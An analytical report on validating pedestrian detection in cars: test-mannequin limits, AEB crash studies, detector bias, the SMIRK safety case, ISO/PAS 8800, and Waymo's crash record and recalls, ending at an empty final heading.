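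### Why a dummy is easier than a person

The pedestrian mannequin has a fixed height, prescribed clothes and a regular walk. It crosses at constant speed and never turns back, bends down or carries an umbrella. Fixing these details makes tests in different places comparable, but it also means developers know exactly what the car will face.

A developer can add thousands of images of the mannequin to the training data. It might do so without intending to game the test, because recordings from its own track tests are a convenient source of labelled examples. The network then learns the features that distinguish the mannequin from its background, such as its outline or the platform under its feet, and these will overlap only partly with the features of real pedestrians. If the network misses the mannequin in one run out of 1,000 but misses 5% of real people in the dark, it will still pass all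 five runs 99.5% of the time. The statistics in the previous section would then be valid only for the mannequin.

FMVSS 127 reduces this problem for speed, because NHTSA may choose any value in a range. The rule could do the same for appearance, for example by having testers draw at random from a set of approved dummies and clothes. Developers would know the set but not which combination would be tested, so they would have more reason to train for people in general. NHTSA would have to make sure that every combination was fair, and carmakers would surely challenge some.

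### Does AEB prevent crashes?

Crash records involve real people instead of dummies, but they are available only after the cars are on the road. The results for collisions between vehicles are good. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, reported in January 2025 that AEB cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. This is slow progress given how much neural networks improved over that period, and it gives some support to the agency's complaint about the technology.

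The evidence on pedestrian crashes is less favourable. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the insurer-funded IIHS compared cars from model years 2017 to 2020 with and without pedestrian AEB, using nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. The cars with AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% at night under street lights. She found no difference on dark roads without lighting, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

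Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) likewise reported that AEB systems prevented almost no crashes on unlit roads at night. More than three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in poor light, so AEB helped least where much of the danger was. This is the best argument for the FMVSS 127 tests in darkness. The cars in the study are now several years old, and the IIHS has since added night tests to its own ratings, so newer cars may do better.

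The Partnership's estimate for pedestrian AEB was 9%, a third of Cicchino's. The two are not directly comparable, since the Partnership used a different set of vehicles and also counted cyclists, whom many of the systems were not designed to detect. Still, the difference is large enough to leave Cicchino's 27% unsettled. Both studies are also weakened by the possibility that buyers who paid extra for AEB drive more carefully than others, a difference that statistical adjustments for age or sex can't fully remove.

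### Reflective clothing

Road workers and runners wear reflective strips so that drivers can see them at night. In January 2025, the IIHS published tests of how AEB responds to people wearing these strips. It drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a jacket with reflective strips, or reflective strips on its limbs that mark the movement of the joints. People very easily recognise a walking person from this movement.

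Across all trials, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru hit it only once. With reflective strips on the dummy's limbs, the Honda did not slow down.

The cause is uncertain because the IIHS did not have access to the networks. Reflective strips could break up the outline of the body in headlights, and training images may contain few people wearing them. The Subaru's result shows that AEB can avoid the problem. Three cars are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that wearing reflective clothing, as safety campaigns recommend, can make a person harder for a car to detect. The federal test would not reveal this, because its adult mannequin wears a plain dark shirt and trousers.

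### Children and people with darker skin

Researchers have also measured whether detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern grouped pedestrians in American street images by whether their skin was lighter or darker. Standard detectors were about five percentage points less precise for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor the number of partly hidden people explained the gap.

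Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues later tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images. The first version of their paper, in August 2023, reported that the detectors found adults about 20 percentage points more often than children, and people with lighter skin 7.5 points more often than people with darker skin. Newspapers repeated both figures. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reported a gap of about 20 points for children, but its summary omitted the figure for skin tone and described the unfairness as "particularly related to age". The evidence on skin tone is therefore much weaker than the early headlines suggested. It also rests on fewer labels, 3,513 against 20,115 for age, because skin tone is hard to judge when a person is a few dozen pixels high.

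Neither team tested a car on sale. The detectors were research models that used only cameras, and radar does not depend on skin tone. Carmakers could settle the question for their own systems by publishing the share of people detected in each group at the same distance and in the same light, but they rarely do.

The gap for children has at least one simple cause, which affects any camera. A child 1.15 metres tall appears as large at 26 metres as a 1.8-metre adult does at 40. A detector that can find people only once they reach a certain size in the image, and finds the adult at 40 metres, will find the child only at 26. From 60 km/h, a car with a half-second delay and hard braking at 8 m/s² also needs 26 metres to stop, so it would stop well short of the adult but have no margin for the child. FMVSS 127 tests the child only in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, a speed from which the car stops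 in 19 metres, so a car with this weakness could pass.

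## Arguing for the detector itself: the SMIRK safety case and ISO/PAS 8800

A track test shows whether a car stops for a mannequin, but not whether its detector would recognise other pedestrians. A safety case can make claims about the detector itself, including its training data, error rates and response to unfamiliar images. Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, and one of the few complete public examples is for SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swedish companies and researchers built the system in a two-year project and published its code, data and safety case.

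The SMIRK safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method described in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument. The method calls for 34 items in total, such as specifications, data sets and test results.

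### Scope: one pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision. If this is below four seconds, a YOLOv5 network, a widely used open-source detector, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then exclude impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

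The claim at the first stage is that the camera software, including the anomaly detector, meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The domain is deliberately small, but the safety case is still long.

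The evidence for the scope includes a hazard analysis by engineers from all the partner organisations. They identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They judged that a driver could easily compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do almost nothing about ghost braking.

The first judgement is questionable, because emergency braking matters most when the driver has failed to brake. In its favour, a car whose emergency braking misses a pedestrian is no worse than one without the function, provided the driver doesn't rely on it. The second judgement is more cautious than the Tesla complaints would suggest, since most of those drivers could override the braking with the accelerator. But the Teslas usually braked less hard than SMIRK, which always brakes at full power.

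The safety case also depends on work that the project did not do. According to RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, it assumes compliance with ISO 26262 and provides no assurance of external tools. It does not cover the radar either. If the radar fails to report a pedestrian, the camera image never reaches the detector, and the car hits the pedestrian even if every claim about the detector is true.

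### Requirements: from a hazard to a percentage

The claim at the second stage is that the requirements for the camera software correctly express what the car must do. The car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" leads to limits on missed pedestrians, and the "only if" to a limit on false detections.

The requirement on ghost braking can serve as an example, because it leads all the way to a setting in the detector:

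1. The car must not brake hard unless a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The camera software must therefore reject objects that do not resemble the pedestrians in its training data.
3. Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
4. To achieve this, the developers set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448.

The 80 metres roughly fit the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. But if a pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the time to collision falls below four seconds at 94 metres, where none of the limits apply.

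The SMIRK safety case supports its requirements with evidence from a formal inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately, then compared their findings and checked the corrections. Inspection is a good way to find gaps and ambiguities, and this one led to two new requirements, that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance.

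However, an inspection can't show that the numbers are strict enough. The required detection rate of 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues confirmed that SMIRK could achieve it, but to show that 93% makes the car acceptably safe, they would also have needed a limit on collisions for the whole car and an estimate of how many missed images lead to a collision.

### Data: eight people and five shapes

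In the third stage, SMIRK's developers claim that the data are good enough to train and test the detector. AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The developers generated all their images in the simulator, which marks the position of each pedestrian exactly, so labelling errors are a minor concern.

Each of eight human figures crosses or walks along the road in 616 scenarios, which vary in speed, angle and distance. Five simple shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) represent everything else that might be on the road, in 20 scenarios each. As evidence, the developers checked the distributions of distance, position and colour, and compared the mix of people with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the figures, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths.

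The developers divided the figures between three data sets, so that the detector would face new people in each test:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

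This makes the tests harder than if the same pedestrian appeared in all three sets, but it also means that the detector learned from only three pedestrians, none of them a child. The training set therefore lacks some of the pedestrian types that the requirement calls for, although the complete collection includes them all.

The lack of variety is worse for objects other than people. In real street images, every tree, sign and parked car helps the detector learn to tell people from other things. In the simulator, only scripted objects appear. Only 0.23% of the development images show a cylinder, and another 1.75% show an empty road. The SMIRK safety case acknowledges that this limits what the data can establish, and leaves open how to specify examples without people for synthetic data.

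The images also differ from real use because the car stood still while the simulator recorded them. SMIRK has to work while the car is driving and braking.

### Training: choosing a threshold

At the fourth stage, the developers argue that they trained a suitable network in a suitable way. Their evidence is a log of their decisions and the results on the internal test data. They used about 80% of the development images for training and kept the rest for choosing settings. They always put successive images from one video in the same part, because otherwise the network could have scored well by recognising near copies.

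The developers set the threshold of 0.448 using 27,843 images they had kept back. A limit of 0.1% allows about 28 false detections in that many images. If cylinders were as common there as in the development data overall, the developers tuned the defence against ghost braking on only about 64 images of that one shape.

SMIRK's pedestrian detector too often mistook other shapes for pedestrians. On the internal test data, false detections within 80 metres reached 0.42%, four times the limit. The developers could have raised the threshold, but the detector would then have missed more pedestrians. They relied instead on the anomaly detector, which they had planned from the start.

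This anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the part of the image containing the supposed pedestrian to 1,024 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. If the average squared error between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object. Adding the autoencoder reduced false detections on the internal test to 0.012%, well within the limit.

### Verification: what the averages hide

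The claim in the fifth stage is that the finished software meets its requirements on data not used to develop it. Engineers from another company, Infotiv, who had not helped develop the network, tested this on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
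| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Again, the detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, and adding the anomaly detector corrects this. However, misses within 50 metres then rise about eighteenfold. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement, but their published tables give reasons to doubt this.

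SMIRK's requirement is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more. The paper compares the results with a limit of 3% instead and does not explain the change. In the test, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses, which is within the 3% limit but does not meet the requirement as written.

A second problem is that the false detection rate is calculated over all images, and 97% of these show a pedestrian, so they reveal little about ghost braking. Subtracting the scenarios with people from the total leaves 1,000 images from the scenarios with cubes and pyramids. By the same subtraction, the detector alone produced 456 false detections in these images, or nearly one for every two. Even a detector that reported a pedestrian in all 1,000 would have a rate of only about 0.5% over the whole set. The 0.1% limit sounds strict mainly because shapes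 are so rare in the data.

The measure also counts some harmless errors, such as a box around a real pedestrian that overlaps too little with the correct box. The SMIRK team found this hard to explain even among themselves, and recommend training staff in what such figures mean.

The anomaly detector rejected all the shapes, but it also rejected pedestrians that the object detector had found in 2,762 images. All these pedestrians were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of the images show the construction worker. The number of times he was missed rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the woman rose only from 74 to 87.

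His clothes may have looked too different from those of the three people in the training data. If so, the anomaly detector worked as intended, since its task is to reject unfamiliar objects, but when it rejects a pedestrian, the car does not brake. Road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

The published results do not include a miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres, but we can estimate it. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close-range images of pedestrians, or some 29,000. The rejections alone would then give him a miss rate of nearly 9%, above the limit of 7%. The average across all three figures is 3.2%, within the limit, because the other two had much lower miss rates.

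The paper calls children the most troublesome group and reports a separate miss rate for them, 0.81% within 50 metres. It gives no separate rate for the construction worker, although SMIRK is supposed to detect pedestrians whatever their appearance. Children were a problem mainly beyond 80 metres, where the software missed them in 24% of images. The paper attributes this to the few pixels a distant child occupies, and treats such distances as outside the ODD.

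### Deployment: braking in the simulator

In the last stage, the claim is that the software still meets its requirements as part of the complete braking system, and the evidence comes from simulated drives. Varying the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction along with the speed of the car gives 2,430 combinations. The testers chose 25 of these so that every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, occurs together at least once. This is efficient, but it can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. They also ran 13 scenarios with shapes, and repeated the tests with small random changes.

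SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios, including those with the construction worker. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, but these count as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake, not whether it prevented the collision.

In one collision, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking usefully cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. This result is harder to explain, because with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car should have slowed to about 11 m/s.

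The published measurements show no delay between the radar's warning and the start of braking. But they begin only when the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds, so they would not reveal a late warning. A fault in the radar, the brakes or the simulator could explain the result. This test would be the most important one to investigate for someone deciding whether the car is safe, but the paper says only that SMIRK "brakes but barely reduces the speed".

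The deployment argument also has to show that the system can handle its known errors. AMLAS requires a log of these, and SMIRK's log lists the anomaly detector's unreliability for close objects. The developers therefore switched the detector off for objects within ten metres. They also made every rejection permanent, so a rejected object cannot trigger braking later. This helps avoid braking for a cone that looks human in one image. But if the software wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, it will ignore her for the rest of the encounter, and only the driver can prevent a collision.

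Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes a different one, which probably makes the radar's task easier than it is on a real road. They have not analysed how far the argument would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages would change most. RISE states that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

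### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

AMLAS is a university's guidance for many industries. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published a document specifically for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full international standard. This one covers safety-related AI on board mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 26262, which addresses faults, and ISO 21448, which addresses failures that occur without a fault. It also covers some uses that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

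The document describes a safety lifecycle for the AI system. Engineers first derive the AI system's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements. They then select a type of model and an architecture, prepare the data, train the model and test it, first alone and then as part of the larger system. They also analyse how the model's errors could cause harm. If the model fails a requirement, or meets it only under some conditions, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add a safeguard or restrict the function, for example by turning it off in dense fog.

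Data have their own lifecycle, in which developers must analyse how gaps or errors in a data set could cause a safety problem, take measures against them, and link each data requirement to the safety requirement it supports. For SMIRK, such an analysis might have led developers to ask what happens when the training data contain no construction workers.

The safety case, which ISO calls an assurance argument, draws on the results of all these steps. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on evaluating the argument and discusses how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. It also covers confidence in the software tools used to develop the model, which the SMIRK safety case simply assumes.

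After the car goes on sale, the maker has to collect data from the road and periodically re-evaluate the detector's safety case, because both the traffic around the car and the software change. If new risks appear, the maker may need to retrain the model, revalidate it and seek approval again before sending it to cars.

### A stop-sign detector, step by step

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to an example. He is a co-author of AMLAS, and he wrote it for BSI, the British standards body. The example is a camera system that detects traffic signs for a self-driving car. One chain runs from the danger of missing a stop sign to a test in fog:

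| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Misses no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Finds stop signs within 80 m in 95% of images, and places them within 1.2 m of their true position |
| Measurable target | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, in all specified weather and light |
| Data | Examples of every possible combination of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction |
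| Evidence | The chosen model meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5 |

The chain shows which evidence supports which requirement and where the support is weak. The example gives no value for the permitted number of missed signs, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is enough. The 95% is also measured over images rather than signs, so the misses could all be of the same sign. If 20 signs each appeared in equally many images, a detector could meet the requirement by finding 19 of them every time they appeared and never finding the twentieth, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20.

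Mean average precision combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds into one number, averaged over object classes. For a single class, it is the area under the precision-recall curve. If a detector finds 90% of stop signs without any false detections and misses the rest at every threshold, its average precision is 0.90. It meets the measurable target but fails the 95% requirement that the target is meant to represent. Hawkins writes that engineers must justify the choice of target, but the example does not include the calculation.

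The data requirement is also more demanding than it looks. The six listed conditions have three or four levels each, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. With 43 classes of sign, this makes about 74,000 cases to cover, but the data set has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers merge rare classes and add artificial rain, fog and glare. Even so, many cases would have only one example or none. The table meant to show how the images are distributed over the conditions is mostly blank, because the document is an illustration and does not report on a real product.

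The images come from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use and argue that the cameras are comparable. This may be enough for the signs, but it does not show that the backgrounds, sign positions and weather are similar.

The last step in the argument is a fog test, which is meant to show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. The test adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to images until the model no longer meets the target. But the haze scale is not converted into visibility in metres, and nobody tested a human driver on the same images. The result shows how much artificial haze this model tolerates, which is useful for comparing models, but it does not support the claim that the detector is as good as a human driver.

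Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that engineers would repeat many times. A second pass could fill several of these gaps, for instance by setting separate targets for precision and recall.

### What the document leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a maximum error rate for detectors. ISO says that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. This is reasonable, since parking at walking pace and emergency braking at 70 km/h need different limits. However, two carmakers can both follow the document while one accepts ten times as many missed pedestrians as the other.

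ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out hazard analysis because other standards cover it for the vehicle as a whole. It focuses on machine learning, but ISO notes that it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which nearly all modern detectors use. It also excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle.

A full standard is at an early stage. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first of a planned series, was a preliminary work item in March 2026 and has since become an approved project. It will cover definitions and concepts, so any numerical limits would have to come from a later part, regulators or manufacturers.

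### Complete in form, weak in substance

The main objection to safety cases for neural networks is that a maker can complete every step and still have a poor argument. SMIRK supports this objection. It has all 34 items, an independent test team and a peer-reviewed paper, yet its tables suggest that the software rejects one kind of pedestrian too often and fails one of its own requirements.

The structure itself may contribute to the problem. Each stage asks for evidence that supports a claim, so its authors naturally look for results that do. The diagrams show that a claim has evidence but not how strong it is. As a rough illustration, suppose an argument depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is

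0.95¹⁰ = 60%

A reader who checks each assumption separately might find every one of them convincing, and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

Oliver Willers and co-authors argued in 2020 that accuracy figures alone cannot establish safety, and that it was an open question how to decide when a safety case covers a particular concern well enough. Borg and colleagues discuss this work and respond by testing the whole SMIRK braking system as well as the detector. This produces better evidence, since it revealed two collisions that counting detected pedestrians would not have shown, but the pass criterion did not count those collisions.

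The developers' other reply, openness, is stronger. They published results for each group, with and without the anomaly detector, so outsiders can find the problem with the construction worker. Nobody could have challenged a bare statement that SMIRK met its requirements. A flawed safety case can also be useful, because it shows which step to correct. Here the developers could add construction workers to the training data, or have the car brake gently for unfamiliar objects instead of ignoring them.

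Commercial safety cases lack this advantage unless a regulator or independent assessor sees the underlying data. Tesla's requests for confidentiality show how little of this evidence may reach the public. Even for SMIRK, which was tested in a simulator, the industrial partners were so reluctant to risk liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Companies are therefore unlikely to want to publish a safety case for a real car.

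The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy makes a bolder claim in *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, saying that the method produces a "compelling" safety case and provides assurance that a system will perform safely and as expected. The method has also passed peer review, in Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi's *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (2025). But the SMIRK team followed AMLAS carefully, and even held a workshop with its developers, which evidently did not prevent the weaknesses in the team's argument. A carmaker's use of AMLAS is therefore only modest evidence that a detector is safe.

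One possible remedy is to require a separate justification for each important step. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes examples of "assurance claim points" for justifying confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. At such a point, SMIRK's developers would have had to explain why false detections per image are a good measure of ghost braking when 97% of the images show a pedestrian, and they would probably have noticed the problem while writing the explanation.

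Reviewers can also look for results that would defeat a claim. They could ask for the detector's error rate for each group of pedestrians at each distance, choose their own test images, and examine every collision, including any that counted as a pass. This takes more time than checking that all 34 items exist, and it requires reviewers who understand neural networks and have no stake in the product.

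## Evidence from driving: Waymo's crash record and recalls

Once a system is in service, its crash record can be used to test the safety case's predictions about how it will perform on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes an unusually detailed record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also recalled its driving system at least eight times between February 2024 and November 2026. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways.

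### 275 million miles without a death

How far must a fleet drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers? Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked this out at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. About 1.09 people die in American traffic for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had exactly this rate and deaths occurred independently, its chance of driving n miles without one would be

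(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Four days after the Tempe crash, Smith (2018) quoted RAND's example to a system safety mailing list in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. In that example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles.

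Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly this distance, but it publishes no separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The national rate implies about three deaths over that mileage. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes many more miles if the improvement is modest. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of five billion miles for a 20% improvement, but criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection makes little difference here. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would cause more than 40 deaths over five billion miles, enough for the normal approximation to work well, and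 the 275-million-mile figure does not use that approximation.

The website Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. With the site's figures, the required distance rises to about 300 million miles.

RAND's formula also leaves out what engineers know about a car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the same mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. For example, suppose engineers are 80% sure that a car has half the human death rate, and otherwise expect it to have twice that rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be 95% sure of the lower rate. But this result is only as reliable as the initial 80% estimate, which has to come from a safety case.

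Both calculations assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. In its 170-million-mile update, Waymo reported driving just over four million miles a week. At that rate, a release used for ten weeks would cover about 40 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths over that distance, so a single release's record is too short to show that its death rate is low.

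### Counting injuries instead

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury data can show sooner whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number expected from human drivers. The counts are calculated from the rates and reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

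| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in its car. It takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The first row covers crashes in which a police report records someone as killed or incapacitated. The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the areas where its cars drive most.

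Over 40 million miles driven in ten weeks, human drivers would have about 150 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 27. If a new release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, the company would probably notice within that time. It would not notice if serious-injury crashes doubled, because the expected number would rise only from 0.4 to 0.9.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used this method in a peer-reviewed 2025 journal article covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives their main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo (2026) has since reported reductions in serious injury crashes of 92% by December 2025 and 94% by March 2026, but these latest figures have not been peer reviewed.

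### Is the human benchmark fair?

San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in its benchmark could distort the total. That benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.56). If the San Francisco benchmark were twice the true rate, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 76% instead of 82%.

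Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74%. With both changes it would be 64%, which is still large. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, but that comparison depends on very few crashes. If Waymo had missed three serious-injury crashes, for example because it could not obtain the police reports, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

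The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a sober driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Its evidence on car age is stronger. In a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. This supports the comparison with the benchmark, but Waymo was involved in the study.

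Empty cars probably explain little of the difference. Robotaxis sometimes travel without passengers, so fewer people can be injured, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Its cities get hardly any snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

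Waymo chooses which results to display. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it refocused the page on the most severe outcomes in June 2025, though figures for minor collisions can still be downloaded. Other researchers can check the crashes against NHTSA's files, but they depend on Waymo for the mileage.

An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, so it doesn't need mileage data. It reports that its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This supports those reductions, but a comparison of crash types cannot show that the total crash rate is low.

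### Eight recalls

The recalls show where the system failed, which an average rate does not.

| Filed | What happened | What failed | How Waymo learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Prediction | Crashes |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole | Perception and map | Crash |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates and chains 16 times | Perception or planning | Internal review |
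| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Prediction, then planning | Field monitoring |
| May 2026 | A car entered flood water | Planning | Incident |
| July 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times | Perception or planning | Incidents |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | Not yet established publicly | Incidents |
| November 2026 | A car moved off after a police officer had stopped it | Apparently memory | Crash |

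In the incident behind NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's software mispredicted how the pickup would move, and a Waymo car hit it. Several minutes later, another Waymo car with the same software hit the same pickup.

A Waymo car hit a pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the perception system had detected the pole but given it "a low damage score", which underestimated the effect of hitting it. Such a score presumably lets a car drive over leaves or a plastic bag without braking. The map also lacked a hard road edge that would have kept the car away.

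Tesla's Summon also has trouble detecting thin objects such as gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes Waymo's collisions with these objects to how the software detected or responded to them, without separating the two. Waymo had identified the problem before NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. In a letter during that investigation, NHTSA wrote that several of the collisions it was examining involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

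The school bus recall shows how a software change can undermine an earlier record. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused the problem only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then treated cars that had stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing as obstructing it, and they drove on. Correct encounters with buses before August, however many there were, were no longer good evidence of how the cars would behave.

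Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing an increase in these events, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood case, in which perception worked but the empty car still drove into the water. It had detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road and slowed down before driving in. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by keeping its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, which did not improve the software.

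The incident with the police officer resembles the loss of tracking history in Tempe. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when the officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The software apparently did not retain the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer.

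### Did the fixes work?

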